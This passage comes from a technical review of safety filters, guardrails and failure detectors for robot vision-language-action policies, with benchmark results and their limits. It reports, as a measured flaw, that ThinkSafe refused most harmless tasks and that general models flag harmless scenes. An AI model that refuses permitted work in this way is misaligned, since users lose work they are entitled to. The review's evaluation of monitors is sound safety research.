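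| One way, 300 mm | 46.0% | 29.2% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 56.4% |
| Back and forth, 300 mm | 59.6% | 41.7% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 43.9% | 51.9% |

On average, the filter lowered the collision rate from 65.62 to 27.27 percent and raised safe success from 29.35 to 50.43 percent. Overall task success hardly changed, at 62.93 percent without the filter and 61.38 percent with it. The filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its higher rate of safe success than AEGIS was not statistically significant.

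These collision rates include very light disturbances, because the benchmark counts a collision whenever the obstacle shifts by more than 1 mm. If only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard are counted, the rate falls from 53.85 to 13.17 percent.

The filter also worked on a small physical arm, an SO-101, while a person moved a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the trials were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. But the tests covered only four tasks, and a hazard moved by hand never follows the same path twice. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it.

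### When the guarantee no longer applies

Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as a measured result because the deployed filter does not meet the conditions of the proof. Those conditions include a stationary hazard whose shape and position are known exactly, a safe starting state and continuous correction. The filter also uses the gripper command to estimate how each link will move, and the real joint motion can differ from that estimate.

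Ignoring the hazard's speed matters most near people. Suppose a hand is 5 cm away and approaching at 1 m/s. With α = 10, the gap may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the arm would have to retreat at 0.5 m/s. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would let the arm move toward it at 0.5 m/s. Agarwal's tests hardly reveal this weakness because the hazards moved at only 0.05 m/s.

When the program has no solution, Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original action and records the event. This default is dangerous because the filter stops correcting actions just when the arm may already be touching something. The program ignores the hazard's motion, so standing still satisfies all five constraints as long as every computed clearance is positive. Unless the solver itself fails, the program therefore becomes unsolvable only after a clearance has become negative, for example because the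 hazard has moved up against the arm. Agarwal leaves safe fallback behaviour to future work.

A filter that includes the hazard's speed can run out of solutions earlier than one that ignores it. If the hand approaches as before and a wall is 2 cm behind the arm, the arm must retreat at 0.5 m/s or more because of the hand, but at most 0.2 m/s because of the wall. Wilkinson and colleagues include the obstacle's motion in their filter and acknowledge that avoiding a fast obstacle can require the robot to move faster than it is able to.

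### Guarding what the robot holds

Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions that AEGIS fails to prevent to perception errors and unguarded links, but Agarwal's tests suggest that there are other causes. With a stationary hazard, the robot collided in 25.19 percent of runs when the filter with five ellipsoids relied on cameras, and still collided in 14.44 percent when the filter received the hazard's exact geometry.

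One likely cause is the object in the gripper, which neither filter guards separately. VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, covers the whole arm with sample points and adds points for whatever the gripper picks up. With points 2 cm apart, it checks several hundred at every step.

The filter also replaces the ellipsoids around obstacles with a map of the occupied space. It computes h by solving Poisson's equation over the free space, with h set to zero on every obstacle surface. In two dimensions, h is shaped like a membrane fixed along the obstacles' edges and pushed up by air pressure. Because h rises smoothly from each surface, a single function covers any number of obstacles of any shape.

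The team compared the filters in 1,600 SafeLIBERO runs each, using its own version of the test procedure.

| Filter | Runs without a collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, and most of this improvement came from guarding the held object. But it completed fewer tasks, so the two filters achieved similar rates of safe success. In tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 49.5 percent without a filter to 39.0 percent with one. Some failures occurred when the policy reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

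For a robot near people, reducing collisions probably justifies completing fewer tasks. In a test on a real Franka arm, VLPSA kept the arm and the banana it held clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm completed the task twice. The system needed two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around the table. The test was a single continuous trial, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

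### Using the policy's attention to find the target

When a robot should pick up a cup, the filter has to treat that cup differently from the glass beside it. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to name the obstacle, but this is too slow to repeat at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains this information from the VLA model itself.

Such a model contains many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each part of the image influences a calculation. The team found one head in π0.5 that consistently gave the most weight to the object the policy was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, scores each object by adding up this weight over recent steps and dividing it by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score highest just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter exempts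 it and treats everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats all the objects as obstacles.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. With object tracking and the quadratic program, the filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available at 20 steps a second. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot stops.

The team added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a simplified version of AEGIS that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table averages the published results over the four groups of tasks.

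| Obstacle | Filter | Collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | None | 82% | 16% |
| Stationary | Baseline | 21% | 59% |
| Stationary | KNOWS | 27% | 57% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 21% |
| Moving | Baseline | 71% | 26% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 27% | 56% |

The large gain with moving obstacles shows that a filter must keep updating obstacle positions. It is weaker evidence for the value of attention, because KNOWS tracked the obstacles and the baseline did not. A fairer test would have given both filters the same tracker. The main practical advantage of using attention is that the exempted object can change during a task, from the cup to the shelf where it belongs, without another call to a slow model. However, attention identifies the object the policy is reaching for, which may be the wrong one.

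KNOWS protects only the gripper. Park, Zhang and colleagues also say their barrier function provides a practical safety margin but doesn't formally prove separation, because it simplifies the test for whether a plane lies between two ellipsoids.

### Projecting actions onto a constraint manifold

ATACOM converts every action into a safe one with a formula, so it has no quadratic program that could lack a solution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes how the method turns an inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable μ. If d is the distance to a wall, the rule d ≥ 0 can become

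d = ½μ²

The points (d, μ) that satisfy this equation form a curve. With many joints and rules, they form a higher-dimensional surface, the constraint manifold. A robot that moves only along this surface never breaks a rule. The directions along the surface at the current point form its tangent space, and ATACOM translates the policy's action into a movement in that space.

On the curve above, the distance changes at μ/√(1 + μ²) times the requested speed. If d is in metres and the policy requests 1 m/s towards the wall, the arm moves at 0.71 m/s from 50 cm away, 0.30 m/s from 5 cm and 0.14 m/s from 1 cm. Close to the wall, the speed approaches the stopping rule v = √(2ad) from the section on kinematic limits, with a = 1 m/s², so the arm brakes almost evenly. A barrier condition with a fixed α instead requires the hardest braking at the start.

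Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, give the full formula as

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B a_policy

The matrix B contains the tangent directions, a_drift compensates for motion from the robot's own dynamics, and a_err pulls the robot back if a disturbance pushes it across a limit. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), the robot returns to the manifold from anywhere in a certain region around it, and disturbances can cause only limited violations.

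Tölle and colleagues added this layer to π0 on a Franka arm without retraining π0 for it. π0 supplied actions 15 times a second, and the layer recalculated its correction about 60 times a second. In three pick-and-place tasks, every run with the layer was safe, while without it the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. Average task success was about the same with and without the layer, but the layer noticeably reduced success in the most cluttered task. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average with the layer and 23 without it.

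In the easiest task, the arm succeeded more often and finished two seconds sooner with the layer, because it no longer pushed its gripper into the table. Another test used a simulated robot that plays air hockey, controlled by a different model. The layer kept the robot within its limits at every stage of the model's training.

ATACOM needs an exact, smooth formula for every rule and a model of how the robot moves. In the pick-and-place tests, the researchers marked the obstacles in the camera images themselves, so the results show how well the layer controls the arm when the obstacles' positions are given. Like the quadratic program, ATACOM uses only the current state and doesn't plan a path around obstacles.

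### Finding a way back to the task

The nearest safe action may take the robot to a position from which the policy cannot finish the task. This may also explain why a barrier filter did worse than braking on the path in the sorting task described in the previous section. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses the problem by training the policy on more varied demonstrations, which prepare it for positions a filter may push the robot into.

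A filter can also use the rest of the action chunk to plan a detour. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the filter adds up the movements in the chunk to predict the gripper's path. If an obstacle blocks that path, the filter generates one route to the left and one to the right, and chooses between them by clearance, progress, length and distance from the original path. The quadratic program then favours actions that follow the chosen route, but they must still satisfy the barrier condition.

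On SafeLIBERO, the detours raised safe success from 47.19 percent with AEGIS to 49.69 percent. That is about 8 more runs out of 320, which could easily be chance. Safe success rose from 41.25 to 55 percent in the tasks that varied the object, but fell from 73.75 to 67.5 percent in those that varied the goal.

### Steering the chunk while the model generates it

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the whole chunk before it is finished. π0.5 generates each chunk of ten actions by flow matching, in about ten rounds. After each round, their method does the following:

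1. Add up the movements in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's next ten positions.
2. Test whether the clearance at each position is at least a fixed fraction of the clearance at the one before, here a tenth.
3. If not, find the smallest change to the ten movements that satisfies this test.
4. Give the corrected chunk back to the model for the next round.

The condition in step 2 is the barrier condition for separate points in time, h_next ≥ (1 − γ)h, with γ = 0.9.

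Suppose the gripper has to be 3 cm further left by the eighth action to clear a glass. Shifting it 3 cm in one action would add 3² = 9 to the quantity that the method minimises. Spreading the shift evenly over eight actions adds only 8 × 0.375² ≈ 1.1, so the method starts the detour early and makes small changes. The model can then adapt the rest of the chunk to these changes in the remaining rounds, whereas AEGIS corrects actions that the model has already finished.

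| SafeLIBERO tasks | No collision, AEGIS | No collision, steered chunk | Task success, AEGIS | Task success, steered chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 75.5% | 76.5% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Varied goal | 81.5% | 88.3% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Varied object | 74.8% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| Several stages | 79.6% | 82.5% | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| Average | 77.9% | 82.8% | 68.1% | 81.6% |

Tasks with several stages benefited most. English and colleagues explain that the robot passes the obstacle repeatedly in these tasks, so the disruption from correcting one action at a time adds up.

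The comparison favours the new method, which received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. The new method also seems to have had more time. In one of the tasks that varied the object, its runs lasted 484 steps on average, but Hu and colleagues stopped AEGIS after 300 steps in that group. AEGIS might therefore have achieved some of the additional successes too with a later cut-off. Steering the chunk is a plausible idea, but these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from it.

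The method guards only the gripper and represents obstacles as spheres. It checks each chunk of ten actions only while the model generates it. If the robot executes all ten at 20 actions per second, half a second passes before the next check. Near people, the robot would still need a filter that checks each action against current measurements.

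## Can a learned model foresee harm that no rule describes?

Some hazards have no simple geometric limit. Whether soup spills depends on how full the bowl is and how the liquid moves. A plate may crack because it lands on a spoon, a tea towel may catch fire beside a hot cooker ring, and a knife on a worktop becomes dangerous when a small child can reach it. An engineer could write a rule for any of these hazards, but nobody can list every such hazard in a home.

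Developers therefore train models to recognise danger from examples. Such a model can predict the outcome of an action, assess the action from what is in the scene, or check for signs that the policy is about to fail.

### Simulating an action first

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a series of actions, often as video. A filter can use one to choose between action chunks:

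1. The policy generates several candidate chunks from the same image.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each chunk.
3. A scoring model rates the predicted outcomes.
4. The robot executes the best chunk, or stops if every score is too low.

The filter needs no formula for spilling, but the world model has to predict the spill and the scoring model has to recognise it. If the world model predicts 80 percent of spills and the scoring model recognises 90 percent of those, the filter catches 72 percent.

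*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines how well such predictions separate failing runs from successful ones. Three quarters of the way through each run, the model detected 53 percent of the failures, with false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs. Additional training on altered actions increased the detection rate to 70 percent. If 10 of 100 runs would fail, the improved model would raise 16 alarms, 9 of them false. The test runs were also part of the training data, so results in a new kitchen could be worse. Using the predictions to pick the best of several candidates did not produce a statistically significant gain in task success.

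### Safety filters in latent space

A latent safety filter predicts a compressed description of the scene, a list of numbers called the latent state z. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed such filters for failures that are hard to write down, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The filter has three learned parts:

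- An encoder turns camera images into z.
- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and an action.
- A classifier, trained on images with failure labels, calculates a margin l(z), which is positive if the state is acceptable.

The filter then uses almost the same formula as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

V(z) = min( l(z), max_a V(z′) )

V is again the smallest margin the robot will reach if it takes the best possible actions, but this version leaves out disturbances such as a person's movement. The software needs no grid because it learns V by trial and error inside the world model, along with a policy that chooses the safest action. In the form given in *When World Models Lie* (2026), the developer sets a threshold δ of zero or more, and the software replaces any action that would take V below δ with the safest action.

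Suppose a robot is tilting an open bag of rice, and δ is 0.1. If it keeps tilting quickly, the next state has a margin of 0.2, but the rice is already sliding, and even the best later actions lead to a margin of −0.1. V is therefore −0.1, and the filter rejects the action although nothing has spilled yet. If the robot tilts more slowly, the next state has a margin of 0.3, and the best later actions keep it at or above 0.15, so the filter allows the action.

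The classifier normally fixes in advance what counts as failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint with an image while the robot is in use. During training, it treats any image from the world model's data as a possible constraint. This could be convenient in homes, since families differ on whether they mind crumbs on the sofa.

V describes the real room accurately only if the classifier and the dynamics model are right. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, explain that a world model can predict unrealistic futures in situations poorly covered by its training data. The filter then overestimates safety and may miss even the kinds of failure it was trained to detect. To prevent this, they measure the model's uncertainty and steer the robot away from situations where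 that uncertainty exceeds a conformal threshold.

### When the world model shows false success

World models tend to predict better outcomes than actually occur. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction described a humanoid trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the world model Wan2.2 generated a convincing video of the robot lifting it. *MiraBench* attributes the error to training data that mostly showed successful manipulation, which led the model to reproduce the usual result.

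*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the size of this bias. Four VLA models supplied 240 action sequences for three two-armed tasks, and people judged whether the predicted videos showed success. A line fitted to the results of earlier world models was

predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

On this line, a policy that never succeeds appears to succeed in about 9 percent of runs, and one that succeeds in 50 percent appears to succeed in 55 percent. Many of the false successes followed failed grasps. Training on counterfactual examples reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found a similar bias when it compared predictions with results from real robots.

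A safety filter needs a world model that predicts which runs will fail, not only how many. Suppose three of ten runs fail, and the world model also predicts three failures, but in different runs. Its success rate is correct, yet a filter that relied on it would let all three failing runs through and block three successful ones. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that even the one that tracked success rates best did not reliably reproduce why a policy failed or under what conditions failures began.

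The scoring model can make the same mistake. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o scored three predicted videos 5, 5 and 4, where 5 means success and 4 near success, although the scene had hardly changed. A robot can reasonably stop when a world model predicts a spill, but a prediction of no spill doesn't justify exceeding a speed or distance limit.

### Screening chunks before the simulation

A world model is most likely to mispredict the results of unusual actions, so it makes sense to screen them out first. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network that rates an action chunk before the robot executes it or a world model simulates it. The network receives the instruction, the camera image, the robot's posture and the chunk. If the rating is too low, the policy generates another chunk, up to a fixed number of attempts.

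The training labels come from a second network that estimates each state's value, meaning how promising the state is. A chunk's basic score is the reward during the chunk, plus the value of the state after it, minus the value of the state before it. If the value falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and there is no reward, the score is −0.1, ignoring the discount for later rewards. If the chunk causes a collision or drops an object, the later value counts as zero, and the score falls to −0.6.

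Some errors cause harm only later, so chunks that end shortly before a failure receive an extra penalty proportional to

e^(−n/κ)

Here n is the number of steps from the end of the chunk to the failure, and κ sets how quickly the penalty fades. If κ is 10, the penalty is 61 percent of its full value for a chunk that ends 5 steps before a failure, and 14 percent for one that ends 20 steps before.

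In simulated household tasks, screening raised average task success from 30.8 to 37.6 percent. On a separate test set, the network let through 2 percent of the invalid chunks. A chunk can also count as invalid for making poor progress, so this figure is not a miss rate for harmful actions. Rating one chunk took 184 milliseconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 29 cm in that time, and every replacement chunk needs another rating.

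### RoboSafe: checking the last steps and the next one

A guardrail can also assess an action based on what the objects in the scene are and what they do. *Probing Collision Grounding* showed that vision-language models are poor at judging clearances, but they may still be able to classify putting metal in a microwave as dangerous.

*RoboSafe* (2025) introduced a guardrail for robots that choose from ready-made actions such as "turn on the microwave". The guardrail receives the instruction, the current image and the proposed action, and needs no access to the policy's internals. Before each action, it makes two checks using a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

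The guardrail first checks the robot's recent steps against rules that the model derives from the instruction at the start of the task. Each rule has a trigger, a required response and a deadline. For example, a robot that turns on a stove may have to turn it off within two steps. If the robot breaks the rule, the guardrail inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. Other rules require one step to come before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before switching it on.

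It then examines the next action. The model lists the visible objects with properties such as sharpness and retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier situations. Similarity of actions counts for 60 percent of the match and similarity of circumstances for 40 percent. The model uses these cases to write a short test in Python, which might check, for instance, whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. The guardrail blocks the action if the test finds a risk. A developer can read the test afterwards, which makes errors easier to trace than they would be from a score alone.

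The table averages the results for three agents based on GPT-4o in the AI2-THOR simulator. ThinkSafe has a model judge every action, and AgentSpec uses rules written by people.

| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed | Long tasks with a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 10% |
| ThinkSafe | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 91% | 9% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% | 37% |

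ThinkSafe prevented almost as many hazardous tasks as RoboSafe but made the robot nearly useless for harmless ones. RoboSafe lost 7 percentage points on harmless tasks, a rough measure of its false alarms. On long tasks, where the order and timing of steps matter, RoboSafe did far better than the alternatives, but almost two thirds of these tasks still had no safe plan.

Many of the instructions for hazardous tasks named the hazard, such as pouring water on a laptop or putting a fork into a microwave before turning it on. Refusing such a request is easier than noticing a fork that nobody mentioned, so the result for these tasks is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

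Checking and executing an action reportedly took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds without the guardrail. An extra 0.02 seconds is very little for a large model that writes out its reasoning, so the figure may not include the model's response time. On a real arm, RoboSafe stopped two staged hazards, one of them a robot swinging a knife.

### EMBGuard: is this action risky in this scene?

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small vision-language models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, specifically as guardrails. Each model receives one image and a proposed action described in words. It classifies the action as risky or harmless, names the type of risk and describes the hazard. The seven types are fire, electricity, falls, cuts, crushing, contamination and toxic chemicals.

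The training data contain 15,100 pairs of images and actions. Many pairs differ from one another in only one respect, so that the model learns to connect the action with the hazard. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but it is harmless to move the strip away or to water the plant when the image shows no strip.

The models learned from generated images and did much worse on real photographs. The larger model was right in 71 percent of cases on held-out generated images but only 54 percent on 329 real photographs, where the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 58 percent. On a balanced sample of the photographs, people were right in 85.6 percent of cases and both versions of EMBGuard in 50.5 percent, which is about what random guessing would achieve if half of the sample was risky.

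Large general models raise many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83 percent of the harmless scenes as risky. In a separate test on step-by-step plans, it caught 88 percent of the risky steps, but only 22 percent of its warnings were correct. Choi and colleagues report fewer false alarms from EMBGuard. All these models date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

A warning also has to describe the danger correctly. A robot that mistakes an electrical risk for a slippery floor may mop up the water but leave the kettle plugged in. Planning models chose a suitable response in 90 percent of cases when they were given the right type of risk and the right hazard, but in only 28 percent when both were wrong.

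One EMBGuard check takes 0.54 seconds with the smaller model and 0.72 seconds with the larger one. This is fast enough to run before a step such as "water the plant", but too slow to check every movement command. EMBGuard also needs the action described in words, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly extend to VLA models. Another component would first have to translate an action chunk into a description, and an error in that description could hide the danger. Even with an accurate description, EMBGuard could not detect a lit stove outside the camera's view.

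### VLESA: judging an action by its purpose

The same action can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. Picking up a knife is normal when somebody is making dinner, but not when they are threatening someone. In *VLESA*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that takes purpose into account. It checks the actions of people instead of robots, using video from a camera the person wears.

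One model uses up to eight frames to infer the person's goal and predict one or more likely next actions. A second model uses the latest frame and the goal to classify one predicted action as safe or unsafe. Its training labels follow 32 general rules, such as avoiding food contamination. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, the second model caught 89.4 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.8 percent of the safe ones.

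The main test used 189 generated videos of situations that turn dangerous, with the right moment to intervene marked by human raters.

| Predicted actions | Alarm at the marked moment | Alarm within 0.5 s of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 72% |
| 3 | 67% | 96% |
| 5 | 72% | 99% |

These figures overstate the method's performance in two ways. An alarm half a second late counts as much as one half a second early, though a glass falls more than a metre in that time. Also, every video contains a danger, so false alarms don't lower the score. A single unsafe prediction was enough to trigger an alarm. If the classifier's errors were independent, predicting three actions at a time would cause a false alarm at 27 percent of harmless moments. At two frames a second, that would be about one false alarm every two seconds. In practice, errors on similar frames would cluster, but an assistant with a false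 alarm rate close to this would still be frustrating to use.

On a robot, the monitor could skip its least certain step, guessing the goal and the action, because the instruction supplies the goal and the policy supplies the action. The classifier already accepts goals from a user, but its judgement can be wrong if the stated or inferred goal is wrong. Hu, Pan and colleagues also note that delay limits the monitor in fast-changing situations, but they don't report how long each check takes.

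### Reading the policy for signs of failure

A failure detector observes the policy and estimates whether the current run will fail. Sentinel, an early example (unrelated to the SENTINEL benchmark of safety rules), used a signal called STAC. Like *ActProbe*, STAC measures how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap. Large disagreement, like the direction reversals in Gupta's experiment, can mean that the policy no longer has a stable plan.

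*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the VLA model's internal activity instead. At each step, a small network takes the numbers in the model's last layer, just before they become an action, and turns them into a failure score. The team trained the network on successful and failed runs of several tasks. Each run needed only a label for its result, so nobody had to mark when a failure began.

They compared this with other signals in simulation on OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST. The table gives the average AUROC for tasks in the detector's training data and for new ones.

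| Signal | What it measures | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty | How improbable the chosen action values were | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| STAC | Disagreement between successive chunks | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Sample variance | Spread of ten actions for the same input | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Feature distance | Whether internal activity is closer to past failures or successes | 0.81 | 0.74 |
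| SAFE | Learned score from internal activity | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first two averages leave out policies that the signal doesn't apply to. STAC worked very well for π0-FAST on new tasks (0.85) but no better than chance for π0 in the same benchmark (0.48), so a developer would have to test it on the specific policy. Sampling ten actions per step also slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by 2.2, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

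One version of SAFE adds up the network's outputs over time. Suppose the output is 0.1 per step in a normal run, and the alarm threshold at each step is 3 above the normal total so far. After 20 normal steps, the total is 2 and the threshold is 5. If the robot then drops a pot and the output rises to 0.8 per step, the total passes the threshold five steps later, when the total is 6.0 and the threshold is 5.5. Adding up the outputs keeps one odd reading from setting off the alarm, but it also delays the alarm when something has gone wrong.

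Gu and colleagues report that SAFE can detect failures early, potentially before they happen. In the examples they show from a real arm, however, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. That is soon enough to call for help with a stuck robot, but too late to prevent it from dropping a glass.

### What the statistical guarantee promises

SAFE's threshold comes from conformal calibration, the method described earlier for position bounds. It has to account for the whole run, because every step is another chance of a false alarm. If each of 50 steps had an independent 5 percent chance, 92 percent of successful runs would trigger at least one. Gu and colleagues therefore calculate a threshold for each point in time:

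δ_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h_t is a safety margin. The margins are set so that a new successful run stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α. With α at 5 percent, at most 5 percent of successful runs should trigger a false alarm.

This guarantee doesn't limit the number of missed failures, since a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. It also doesn't mean that 95 percent of alarms are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches 16 of them. If it also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the 980 successful runs, it produces 49 false alarms, and only about a quarter of its 65 alarms are correct.

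The guarantee also lapses if new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, for example after somebody moves the camera or updates the policy. The calculation does not detect this. Gu and colleagues used thresholds from familiar tasks when they tested on new ones, so their results on the new tasks are measurements without a guarantee. An installer could recalibrate with successful runs in the new setting, but a household changes from day to day, and each change may make the runs no longer exchangeable.

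### Good in hindsight, noisy during the run

A detector that ranks recorded steps almost perfectly can still be of little use as an alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks. Covering part of each image with a black rectangle reduced task success from 57 to 17 percent. They then trained a simple classifier on the activity of one internal layer to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

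Within the failed runs, the classifier identified the last 15 steps before the failure with an AUROC of 0.972. A signal based on how much the actions varied under small image changes scored 0.496, no better than chance. But when Mahato and Ren set an alarm threshold and ran the policy on unaltered images, the classifier raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, because OpenVLA also failed in many runs with unaltered images.

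The two results are compatible because AUROC compares pairs of steps, while an alarm has to be correct at every step. In a run of 400 steps, 15 might precede a failure. If 1 percent of the other 385 exceed the threshold, the robot interrupts its work unnecessarily about four times.

Even the 0.972 is probably too high. The training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and a program labelled the start of each failure using unverified rules. When the disturbance was a shifted camera image instead of a rectangle, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Mahato and Ren describe their result as separation in hindsight and call for tests on independent runs with separately calibrated thresholds.

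A better detector would still miss some harm, because these detectors learn from task failure. A robot that puts away the dishes and leaves a knife where a child can reach it has succeeded at its task, so even a perfect failure detector would not flag it. Training a detector to recognise harm would require recordings of harmful actions, which are rare in demonstrations. Hu, Pan and colleagues faced the same shortage and used a vision-language model to generate the unsafe actions for their training data.

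## How often do robots finish a task unsafely?

The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all trials in which the robot completes the task but breaks a safety rule. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this rate for 24 policies in two widely used simulators. LIBERO simulates an arm working at a table, and RoboCasa-365 simulates an arm on a mobile base in household kitchens.

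The study tested 18 policies in LIBERO, with 800 trials each, and nine in RoboCasa-365, with 900 trials each. Three policies were tested in both. The study kept the original tasks and definition of success, recorded forces, positions and torques, and scored the recordings afterwards.

### Eight safety rules

The table shows how often the robots broke the rules in each of the eight families. Each percentage covers only trials in which the rule applied.

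| Rule | Limit | Trials that broke it, LIBERO | Trials that broke it, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of any contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | Not measured | 35.6% |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
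| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | 0% | Not measured |
| Joint torque | 87 Nm | 0% | 0% |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Some rules can't apply to every task. For example, a robot has to tilt a wine bottle by about 60° to insert it into a rack, so the tilt rule must be off for that task. Fan and colleagues label each task by the kind of movement and the objects involved, and each rule lists the labels it needs and the labels that switch it off. The tilt rule is also off when the robot carries an empty bowl, since nothing can spill. Between three and seven rules apply to each task.

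Rules are turned off for a whole trial, which can hide violations. In one LIBERO task, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it. The rule against moving other objects is off because the stove's knob has to move, so the robot could push something aside while carrying the pot and it wouldn't count as a violation.

### Higher success without higher safety

Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies completed more than 90 percent of their trials but broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of them. In the kitchens, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful trials.

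Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed the most kitchen tasks. Its trials divide as follows:

| | No rule broken | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 44.2% | 37.7% |
| Task failed | 5.9% | 12.2% |

Its success rate is 81.9 percent, the sum of the top row, and its safety rate is 50.1 percent, the sum of the left column. It finished the task unsafely in 37.7 percent of all trials, or 46 percent of the successful ones.

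The next table shows some of the policies whose rank changes with the measure. The severity index in the last column runs from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Simulator | Success | Safety rate | Success but unsafe | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | LIBERO | 97.9% | 80.9% | 17.5% | 0.107 |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 |
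| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 0.255 |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 0.195 |
| π0 | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 |

GR00T-N1.7 completed almost 25 percentage points more tabletop trials than OpenVLA but broke rules more often. In the kitchens, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first of nine policies by success and sixth by safety. The safety ranking means little by itself, because the safest policy was only 3 points ahead, and a safety rate near 50 percent over 900 trials has a margin of error of about 3 points. The comparison with GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 is more informative, because Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed nearly twice as many tasks without being any safer.

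Success and safety are still somewhat correlated. When two policies attempted the same group of tasks, the more successful one was also safer in roughly two thirds of comparisons (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.34). Robots broke a rule in 58 percent of failed trials and 22 percent of successful ones.

A low success-but-unsafe rate can reflect few successes, so it should be read alongside the success rate. π0 has the lowest rate in the kitchens because it completed only a third of its trials, and it still broke a rule in 38 percent of the trials it completed.

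Some of the violations may be due to the tasks. On 26 of 58 tasks, even the safest policy sometimes succeeded unsafely. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful trial of every policy broke a rule. Either the task can't be done as posed without breaking the rule, or the rule is too strict for it, but Fan and colleagues don't determine which.

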